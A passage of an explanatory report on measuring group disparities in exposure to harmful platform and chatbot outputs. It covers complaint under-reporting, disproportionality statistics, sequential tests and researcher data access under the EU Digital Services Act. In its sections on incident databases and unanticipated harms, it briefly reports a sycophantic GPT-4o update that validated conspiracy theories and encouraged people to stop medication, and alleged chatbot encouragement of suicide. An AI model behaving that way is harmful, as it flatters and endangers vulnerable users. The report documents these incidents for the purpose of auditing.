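| Reports per 1,000 users | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Harmful exposures per user | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Group A files 70 percent fewer scam reports per user than group B, but its members see 50 percent more scams. Group A also files a tenth as many reports per video, while the share of its videos that are harmful is half of group B's. Both comparisons understate group A's relative exposure by a factor of five, because group B reports the scams it sees at five times group A's rate.

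People who notice a scam may still not report it if the complaint form is hard to find or exists only in the majority language. If the app translated its scam warnings and the form, group A's complaints would rise even if its members saw no more scams than before.

### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators have the same problem. In the United States, patients, health workers and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention manage. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines*, a study of VAERS reports, explains that analysts cannot calculate how common a side effect is from these reports, because many cases go unreported and there are no reliable data on everyone who received the vaccine.

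Analysts instead look at what people report about each drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the usual two-by-two table:

| | Reports of the side effect | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

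Two common measures come from it:

*Proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]*

*Reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ c) ÷ (b ÷ d)*

The auditor of the video app could replace the drugs with groups of users and the side effect with loan scams. Suppose members of both groups also see an average of 0.4 abusive videos a month, and each group reports abuse at the same rate as it reports scams. Group A then sends 1,200 reports about scams and 800 about abuse, and group B sends 16,000 of each. The proportional reporting ratio is 1.2. The reporting odds ratio is 1.5, which equals the true disparity because group A under-reports both harms by the same factor, and that factor cancels out.

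But the odds ratio is right only because abusive videos are equally common in both groups. If members of group A saw an average of 0.8 abusive videos a month, the group would send 1,600 reports about abuse and the odds ratio would fall to 0.75. Group A would then appear better off because its members saw more abuse.

Analysts typically flag a drug if there are at least three reports of the side effect and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that such a flag, called a "signal of disproportionate reporting", is not an estimate of risk. After this first screening step, specialists check whether the side effect is already known and read the individual reports. A flag alone rarely justifies a regulatory decision.

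The FDA lists potential safety problems it finds in its drug reports on the page *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information*, and explains there that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug has the risk. The list for January to March 2021 has 22 entries. By August 2025, the agency had changed the labelling of at least one product in 14 cases, decided no action was necessary in six, and was still evaluating two. The list contains only the problems that FDA staff chose to pursue, so it doesn't show how often a purely statistical flag turns out to be real.

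Reporting also changes over time. Media coverage and lawsuits prompt more reports, and *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that people are more likely to report serious events than minor ones. If newspapers read mainly by group B ran a series on loan scams, the gap in reporting rates on the video app could widen within a week.

### Testing whether a group is over-represented

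Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapt this kind of monitoring to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of a reference population, such as everyone who applied for a loan or received a vaccine. The comparison combines two things:

*Share of reports ÷ share of population = relative harm × relative reporting*

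A group's relative harm is its rate of harm divided by the average rate for the whole population. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per case of harm, divided by the population average. On the video app, group A sends 7 percent of the reports and makes up 20 percent of the users, a ratio of 0.35. Its relative harm is 1.36 and its relative reporting is 0.26.

The null hypothesis is that a group's share of reports is less than β times its share of the population, where the auditor chooses β. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis and assumes that harmed members of the group are at most b times as likely to report as the average harmed person, the group's rate of harm must be at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if a group has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group's harmed members are more than 25 percent likelier to report than average, then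 the group's members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person.

The conclusion depends on b. Group B sends 93 percent of the app's reports and makes up 80 percent of the users, so a test with β = 1.1 would flag it. An auditor who assumed equal reporting, b = 1, would conclude that its members see at least 10 percent more scams than the average user, when they actually see 9 percent fewer. Group B's true relative reporting is 1.28. With that value, the test guarantees only that the group's relative harm is at least 0.86, which is correct but not very useful.

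Reports can also be false. Dai and colleagues give a second formula for the share of a group that has suffered harm, which allows for this:

*Share harmed ≥ (β − false reporting) ÷ (true reporting − false reporting)*

True reporting is the rate at which harmed members of the group send reports, and false reporting is the rate at which unharmed members do. Both are expressed as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If β is 1.5, true reporting is 2, and false reporting is 1, then at least half of the group has been harmed. The auditor cannot estimate either rate from the reports alone.

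The method requires each group's share of the population, though not a count of exposures. If the auditor believed group A made up 15 percent of the app's users instead of 20, its reports per user would appear to be 0.43 times group B's instead of 0.3.

### Updating the test with each report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an auditor wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Running an ordinary significance test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks the data.

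One of these tests works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each report will come from a particular group. Suppose the group makes up 20 percent of the population and β is 1.5, so the null hypothesis is that it sends less than 30 percent of the reports. With a moderate bet, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 30 percent of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, so a large gain is evidence that the group sends more than that.

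The auditor flags the group when the gambler's money, in dollars, reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With two groups and a 5 percent risk, that is $40. If the group sends 45 percent of the reports, the gambler typically needs about 80 reports to reach $40. In the actual test, an algorithm adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

Over-representation takes much longer to detect in small groups. If a group made up 2 percent of the population and sent 4.5 percent of the reports, the factor would still be 2.25, but the same bet would need about 1,100 reports to detect it. If an audit flags a large group but not a small one, the difference may only reflect their sizes.

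### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided the reports into 29 groups by age and sex and compared them with official data on who had been vaccinated. At β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Two simpler tests that count each group's reports flagged the young men after 34 and 69 reports. Studies identifying young men as the most affected group were published later.

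The result benefits from hindsight, because the researchers searched only for myocarditis, which doctors had already noticed in individual patients. The vaccination data also gave totals by age and by sex but not by both together, so they had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men. Myocarditis is also a favourable case because it is serious and a doctor diagnoses it. Whether someone reports a loan scam probably depends more on the person.

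The second test used 2019 data on 183,000 mortgage applicants to three large US lenders. Applicants counted as harmed if a lender rejected them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No one had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and looked for over-represented groups among 115 combinations of race, sex and age. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

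| Who complains in the simulation | Reports before the first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative harm of the flagged group | Reports before the first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative harm of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone the lenders rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

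The flagged groups had suffered more harm than average, even when most complaints came from people whom the lenders had some reason to reject. Using a stricter β identified worse-affected groups but required many more reports. The quickest counting test was less reliable. In one setting, it raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups' average relative harm was only 1.05.

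This is encouraging, but the simulated complaints depended only on applicants' finances, so applicants of different races with the same finances were equally likely to complain. The experiment does not cover cases like the video app, where members of group A complain less about the same scam.

### Bounding the ratio of reporting rates

The auditor of the video app can correct the comparison if they know how the two reporting rates compare:

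*True disparity ratio = ratio of reports per user × (B's reporting rate ÷ A's reporting rate)*

They don't need to know either rate exactly, and can report bounds for a plausible range:

| B's reporting rate divided by A's | Disparity ratio per person, A to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 |

Group A is worse off if its members are less than about a third as likely as members of group B to report a scam. If an auditor can justify only the estimate that group B's members are 2 to 8 times as likely to report one, the reports don't show which group is worse off.

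Measuring the reporting rates directly takes a lot of data. The auditor could ask data donors which of the scams in their records they had reported, but if group A reports one in 1,000, finding ten of its reports would take 10,000 exposures, or six months of records from about 2,800 donors. It is easier to look for a scam that reached both groups equally, such as one that the app mistakenly sent to every user. If group B filed four times as many reports per user about that scam, the auditor could estimate that its reporting rate for that kind of scam is four times group A's. The ratio could differ for other kinds.

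Researchers have studied under-reporting mostly outside AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, several of them about city residents' reports of local problems, which found that groups often report different types of problem at different rates. Some of those studies also suggest ways to correct for the differences. There is much less evidence about who complains about feeds and chatbots, so an auditor should check a reporting ratio from another setting before using it.

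### Mozilla's attempt to count what people watched

In 2020 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tried to solve the problem by collecting the denominator along with the complaints. Its browser extension, RegretsReporter, let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching and counted how many videos they watched in total, without recording which ones. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. The videos watched by the other volunteers also belong in the denominator.

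Volunteers in countries where English is the main language reported 11.0 of every 10,000 videos they watched. Volunteers in other countries reported 17.5, a rate about 60 percent higher. The confidence intervals are far from overlapping, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures still measure how often volunteers reported videos, not how often the videos were harmful. If volunteers outside English-speaking countries were 1.6 times as likely to report the same video, the difference would disappear. Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting might explain the result, but considers it evidence that YouTube has a bigger problem in languages other than English. The data also don't support the report's heading, "Non-English speakers are hit the hardest", because they record each volunteer's country but not their language, so a Spanish speaker in Texas was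 counted under an English-speaking country.

Mozilla also stopped counting a volunteer's videos after 56 days without a report, reasoning that the person no longer used the extension for its purpose. Suppose someone watches 1,000 videos every 56 days for 280 days and sends two reports, the second on day 56. Mozilla's rule counts only the first 112 days, which gives a rate of 10 reports per 10,000 videos, but the rate over the whole period is 4. If volunteers in some countries lost interest sooner, the rule would raise those countries' rates more.

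Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports, and from their judgements Mozilla estimates that 12.2 percent of the reported videos either should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended there. Among the videos the assistants objected to, 36 percent of the non-English ones were about the pandemic, compared with 14 percent of the English ones. According to Tubefilter (2021), YouTube responded that it could not review Mozilla's data or its definition of "regrettable".

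### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects reports of harm involving AI systems, mostly from the news. As of March 2026, its page *Users of ChatGPT* listed two incidents that harmed those users. In one, search engines and archives picked up more than 100,000 conversations that people had shared from several chatbots. The other was the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him.

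These two entries don't measure how often ChatGPT harms people, because each counts as one incident, although one involved a single person and the other a very large number of conversations. The donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan alone contained about 3,400 health conversations that an AI model rated high-risk, from 1,252 users. Because the database depends largely on news coverage, a group whose problems journalists rarely cover will have few recorded incidents. Dai, Gradu and colleagues exclude such catalogues from their method, which needs many individual reports about one system.

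An auditor can still use the database to learn what kinds of harm have occurred and to read the evidence for them. The leaked conversations, for example, revealed passwords and personal details, a kind of harm that an auditor looking only for harmful answers might not have thought to include in the audit.

### Harms nobody thought to test for

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a reporting system they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences, an administrator would continuously combine the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the company behind the AI system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

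The main argument for using complaints and incident reports is that they reveal problems testers did not anticipate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained on social media that it was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A sock-puppet audit would have found this behavior only if someone had thought to test for it.

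That problem affected many users and produced screenshots that people wanted to share. Accounts of people developing spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT also appeared online, but led to no comparable response from the company. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest this was partly because people told them as individual stories, which a formal reporting system could combine. They also recognise that reports can be biased or malicious, that many people won't know where to send them, and that a company may ignore the results.

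An outside administrator knows almost nothing about users who do not report. The company knows much more, but it can restrict what people may report or keep the findings to itself. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each consumer complaint to the bank involved, which must respond. As far as Dai, Raji and colleagues know, patterns across those complaints have not led to enforcement.

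Low reporting rates also weaken the argument that complaints reveal unexpected harms. If a new kind of harm on the video app affects 500 members of group A, who report one case in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody reports it. For 500 members of group B, who report one in 200, the chance is 8 percent. An auditor who relies on complaints to decide what to test will therefore tend to overlook harms to group A. Reporting forms in the group's language, or help from organisations its members trust, could make that less likely.

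## Requesting a platform's own records under the Digital Services Act

The company that runs a feed can count exposures without volunteers or complaints, because its logs record what it showed to each account. In the European Union, researchers can ask for such records under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Article 40 covers only very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. The video app's ten million users would be too few to qualify, so suppose they all live in one EU country and the app has 60 million users across the Union.

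### Public and non-public data

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform for data that anyone can see on the service, and the platform decides. For data that only the company can see, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that supervises the Act in each EU country. If the regulator approves the application, the researcher becomes a **vetted researcher** for that project.

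| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Typical data | Posts, comments, view counts | Viewing histories, recommendation data, ad targeting, moderation records |
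| Use in an exposure audit | Finding harmful outputs | Counting who received them |

Access to public data has fewer conditions. The European Commission (2025) lists independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, secure data handling, and a request limited to the data needed for research on systemic risks. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that platforms must offer this access in real time where possible, which makes it useful for monitoring.

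But public data could only help an auditor of the video app collect scam videos, because view counts don't show who watched. The research interfaces also omit much of the data the companies hold. According to Tech Policy Press's *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, TikTok's research interface exposes 32 of the 186 parameters that its own web client handles.

### Seven conditions, and an application that failed five

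The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications for non-public data. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions every applicant must meet.

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's application for TikTok data. They wanted to study how payments to influencers and live-streamers on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to return, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026.

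| Condition | Typical evidence | Outcome for Goanta and Iamnitchi |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Employment contract | Failed: documents in the wrong language |
| Independence from commercial interests | Signed declaration | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Funder, amount and duration | Not a reason for refusal |
| Data security and confidentiality | Security plan, letter from the university | Failed: not enough proof |
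| Necessary and proportionate data and time frames | Reasons for each item and period | Failed: not enough justification |
| A purpose linked to systemic risk in the EU | Description of the research | Not a reason for refusal |
| Free publication of results | Commitment to publish | Failed: unclear what they could publish without exposing personal data |

Two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot of the procedure run by the European Research Council. The team had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but concluded that it is an administrative case that someone could later challenge in court. They advise involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If several universities take part, they may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a data leak.

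This is only one refusal, and the team applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should do better. But the refusal shows that a suitable research question is not enough. It also suggests that small organisations without legal staff will struggle, including campaign groups that meet the legal definition of a research organisation.

### From application to access

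The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure.

1. Apply. The researcher submits the application through the Commission's online portal. It can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, which writes an initial assessment and forwards it, or directly to the coordinator where the platform has its EU base, which makes the final decision in either case. Coimisiún na Meán prefers EU researchers to start at home because it expects many applications. It accepts documents only in English or Irish.
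2. Wait for the assessment. The coordinator checks the conditions and can consult data protection authorities and independent experts. It has 80 working days from submission, but can take longer if it gives reasons, for example because the data would leave the EU.
3. Receive the decision. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a **reasoned request**, which states the data, the dates on which access begins and ends, and the means of access. It also publishes a summary on the portal.
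4. Respond to objections. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request. Article 40(5), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, allows two grounds: that the platform has no access to the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform has to propose an alternative.
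5. Go through mediation, if both sides agree to it. A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision on the amendment can ask for a mediator, at its own expense. The coordinator can refuse to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
6. Get the data. The platform has to supply codebooks and other documentation. It can't restrict standard analysis tools or set its own rules on storing and deleting the data unless the reasoned request includes them.

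| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, longer with reasons |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

If every stage took its full time, an auditor would wait nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. The Irish law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may have to appeal soon after it receives a request if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as published by the Law Reform Commission, requires platforms to provide access once Coimisiún na Meán has issued a reasoned request.

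The coordinator can order the platform to send the data to the researcher, or require the researcher to analyse them in a secure processing environment, which the platform or another organisation may run. The operator has to give each researcher an individual login, log every access and provide enough computing power. A secure environment would be adequate for an exposure audit if the auditor can take group totals out of it.

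Researchers must apply separately for each platform, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. An auditor who wants to compare loan scams on three apps therefore has to apply three times, possibly to different coordinators.

### What to request for an exposure audit

The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include individual people's histories of the content they have seen. Platforms must also publish catalogues of their data. Weller considers the existing catalogues superficial, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out.

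An auditor rarely needs individual histories, because most of the quantities in an audit are counts. For the video app, the request could be:

| Item, for each group and month | What the auditor can calculate |
|---|---|
| Number of people who used the app | The denominator for rates per person |
| Number of videos the app showed them | Usage |
| Number of those videos with a "loan scam" label | Harmful share and harmful exposures per person |
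| Number of people who received no scams, 1, 2 to 5, 6 to 20, or more | How concentrated the harm is |
| A random sample of the videos shown, including any the app has since deleted | Whether the labels fit the auditor's definition |

With the first three counts, the auditor could calculate the per-person disparity ratio, 1.5, without sampling error. But the company's labels may miss scams or reflect its own definition of fraud, so the counts are only as reliable as the labels.

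The request has to define "shown". If the app counts a video only after three seconds of viewing, people who quickly skip scams will appear not to have received them. The auditor should request every video that appeared on the screen and, separately, the number watched for at least three seconds.

The app probably doesn't record ethnicity, so the auditor could request counts by language setting and district, then use census figures to estimate each group's exposure, though these proxy labels would introduce errors. Alternatively, volunteers could state their ethnicity and agree to let the platform provide exposure counts for their accounts. That would give accurate labels but bring back selection bias.

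Detailed breakdowns can also make the data less useful. Suppose 6,000 of group A's 2 million members received a password scam, and the auditor asks for the number in each of 1,000 towns. If every town has six recipients and the platform hides counts from 1 to 9 to protect privacy, the auditor learns only that the total is between 1,000 and 9,000, or 0.05 to 0.45 percent of the group. A single national count would have given the exact figure, 0.30 percent.

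The company may also never have counted scams by group. The delegated regulation allows for the possibility that requested data doesn't exist, so a platform could object on that ground. The auditor should therefore request the underlying records as well as the totals, naming the log of videos shown, the moderation labels and the users' settings, for example, and ask to calculate the totals in a secure environment if the platform won't do it.

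Some users will have no profile. The EDPB advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a person uses a feed that is not based on profiling, so a platform might have no inferred age or interests for these users. The auditor should ask the platform to report them as a separate category, because it might otherwise leave them out of the counts.

### Justifying the request

A request must be linked to systemic risk, which the Act describes broadly to include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, minors, public health and elections. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that researchers still debate what the term means, although every application depends on it. A request to audit loan scams could cite illegal content, consumer protection and the right not to face discrimination.

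Germany's coordinator, the Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste, gives examples of possible research questions in its annual report to parliament, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). They include what content platforms show to children and teenagers and how well platforms protect consumers from online financial fraud, which are both questions about exposure. An applicant can cite these examples, along with the platform's own annual risk assessment if it names fraud as a risk.

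The auditor must then show that the data are necessary and, if they are available elsewhere, explain why those sources are inadequate. The auditor of the video app could write that public data don't show which groups saw a video, sock puppets can't measure usage, data donation would need about 15,600 donors per group to compare password scams, and complaints depend on how readily each group reports harm.

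Proportionality means asking for no more data than the research question requires. National counts for six months are easier to defend than the viewing histories of ten million people. The auditor should also justify the period, for instance by explaining that it covers the three months before and the three months after the app introduced a scam filter.

Requests for personal data need a legal basis under the GDPR, and the delegated regulation lists the acceptable ones. For ethnicity and other sensitive data, these are substantial public interest and scientific research. Coimisiún na Meán recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, even where it is unclear whether the law requires one. Requesting only truly anonymous totals would avoid much of this work, although the platform would still have to process personal data to produce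 them.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller replies that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a fair point about public posts, but viewing histories can reveal someone's illness or sexuality. The better answer is that the procedure already lets the coordinator demand a secure environment and the researcher ask for totals.

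The delegated regulation is stricter about trade secrets. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify changing how the platform provides it, for instance by adding confidentiality rules. The trade-secret objection is also weaker against an exposure audit than against a study of the recommender's code. A company could still claim that usage figures by group would help its competitors. The auditor could then work with exact numbers in the secure environment and publish only the disparity ratio, but readers could not check the calculation.

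A third dispute concerns the meaning of "data", which neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines. Annabell argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) that companies use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have designed in advance. Aggregated counts suit an exposure audit only if the auditor chooses the categories. For example, a ready-made table of views by country could not be used to compare groups A and B.

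Researchers could also submit their questions and let the company run the analysis. This would keep personal data inside the company, but the company would control how it counted exposures and which results the researchers saw.

### How many applications have succeeded

Coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that none had led to access by then, but that regulators were getting closer to approving some.

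Four months later there was still no approval, according to Bruns's report of Weller's talk on 16 September. That is the latest available count, and coordinators may have approved some requests by December 2026. Anyone can check, because coordinators must publish a summary of each reasoned request on the Commission's portal.

A data request can easily look like a success when it has only been announced. For example, in October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign and research group, applied to the German coordinator for data on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. The group had already tried to get data about chatbots in February 2024, before the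 European elections, but had to wait 20 months for the delegated regulation.

The German coordinator received eight applications in 2025. Researchers withdrew six to use the public-data route instead. Another applicant withdrew and resubmitted an amended application, which the coordinator forwarded on 29 December to the country where the platform is based. The coordinator's report doesn't name the applicants, so it doesn't show which application was AlgorithmWatch's. But if coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, they had not approved AlgorithmWatch's by then, and there is no sign that they have since.

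Reports of successful applications usually refer to the public-data route, where platforms make the decision. TikTok and YouTube published their acceptance rates under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation:

| | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 34% | 76% |
| YouTube | 33% | 61% |

The companies did not publish the common reasons for rejection, so the improvement could come from better applications, more lenient decisions or both.

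The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German research initiative, had tracked 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, and X had rejected 11 of 23. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, from toolongdidntread, quotes the group's coordinator, L. K. Seiling, who thinks the true rejection rate is higher because researchers report their results voluntarily. Bruns puts X's rejection rate at about three-quarters, which is compatible with the Collaboratory's count if he leaves out applications that X had not yet decided.

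He adds that platforms' application forms differ widely and that some require more information than Article 40 does. In December 2025, Democracy Reporting International (2025) reviewed the access programmes of Meta, TikTok, YouTube, X, LinkedIn, Telegram and Bluesky. Although it counted every way to retrieve data, including tools not built for Article 40, it found that meaningful access was limited in places.

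### Penalties for refusing access

National coordinators assess applications, but the Commission is responsible for punishing platforms that don't comply, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress and opened several other proceedings over public data.

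No one has yet tested these powers on non-public data, because a platform can defy a reasoned request only after a coordinator has sent one. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the X case still shows how the Commission interprets Article 40. In October 2025, before the fine, AlgorithmWatch complained that enforcement had been too weak and that it had waited months for sanctions against X. Slow enforcement especially harms exposure audits, since a company may delete logs while the case continues. An application should therefore ask the coordinator to set an early access date.

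### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service has four months from notification, "by January 2027", to comply with the additional duties, which include Article 40. The exact day depends on when OpenAI was notified. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not yet have to provide ChatGPT records to vetted researchers, but applicants can prepare.

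It is less clear which of ChatGPT's answers the duties will cover. The Act has no category for AI chatbots, and Weller notes that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it now includes search functions. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites. When ChatGPT answers without searching the web, it arguably isn't doing that. But the Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole, and users can't always tell whether an answer involved a search.

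The narrower reading could change the result of an exposure audit. Suppose each person in two groups receives 100 ChatGPT answers a month, one of them harmful, and harmful answers are equally common with and without a web search. If ChatGPT searches the web for 20 of each person's answers in the first group and 60 in the second, records limited to searches would show an average of 0.2 harmful answers per person in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The second group would appear three times as exposed, although people in both groups received the same number of harmful answers.

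An auditor should request counts for all answers, with a marker for those that used a web search. If OpenAI provides only the search answers, the auditor can still report the share of those that were harmful, but should not present the count per person as exposure to ChatGPT as a whole. The broader reading, which covers all answers, seems more useful to regulators because some of the most serious reported harms, such as those in the Raine case, developed in ordinary conversation. A coordinator or a court will probably have to decide which reading applies.

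### Researchers in Britain and the United States

Researchers outside the EU can apply under Article 40, but the Weizenbaum Institute stresses that the study must concern risks in the EU. A British or American auditor could therefore get counts for users in France or Ireland, but not for users at home. Sending personal data to a researcher outside the EU also requires legal safeguards, which may lengthen the assessment of the application.

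Britain has no equivalent system in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create one through regulations, and a taskforce set out steps towards a secure framework in its final report, which Gardener summarises. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, notes that the British government expects Meta to give UK teenagers the protections it has promised American teenagers, but that independent researchers could not check those protections without access to the company's records.

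The United States has no general federal right of access for researchers. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have created one, in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the European Commission's decision on X and called it a secret censorship ruling, although the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish such decisions. The German coordinator reports that after the change of US administration, some companies partly withdrew commitments they had made to comply with the Digital Services Act. An auditor who depends on one platform's cooperation should therefore have donated records or sock-puppet data ready in case that cooperation ends.

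## Checking the figures a platform supplies

A platform that grants a data request can still send figures that are wrong, incomplete or easy to misread. Companies collect most of their data to sell advertising and run their products, so their definition of a "user" or a "view" may differ from the auditor's. A programming error can drop people from a file, and a company may blur or hide counts to protect privacy. The company can also change the system during a study without telling the researchers.

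### Facebook's missing users

In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new body called Social Science One. The dataset it released two years later covered about 38 million web addresses that people had posted on Facebook, according to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*. Researchers could see how often people had viewed, clicked or shared each one, by month, country, age and gender, and for Americans also by political leaning.

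In September 2021, Facebook announced that the data it had given misinformation researchers left out every American whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy had noticed that the data did not match a report on popular posts that Facebook published that August.

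In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected figures. The estimated share of link clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10 percent to 7 percent. The missing users clicked on fake news less often, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

Even the corrected figure was almost three times the 2.5 percent that Allen and colleagues found in a representative panel. Facebook had included only links with at least about 100 public shares, and people publicly share fake news more often than other links with the same number of views. A company can therefore supply accurate counts for every item in a dataset and still give a misleading average because of how it chose the items.

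On the video app, half of group A's members watch a lot and see 1.1 loan scams a month, and the other half see 0.1. Suppose the app's file omits the light users because it has no profile for them. Group A's average then appears to be 1.1 instead of 0.6, and the disparity ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.75. The auditor can catch this by adding up the users in the file and comparing the sum, which would be 9 million, with the app's total of 10 million. The auditor needs to take that total from a figure the company produced for another purpose, such as the user numbers that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish.

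### Privacy noise and small groups

Facebook also deliberately added random noise to the figures using **differential privacy**, a method that prevents anyone from telling whether a particular person's data are included. In the Facebook dataset, the noise hid individual actions, such as one person's click on one link. The noise on view counts had a standard deviation of 2,228, according to *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022). About a third of the counts were therefore wrong by more than 2,228 views, and some came out negative.

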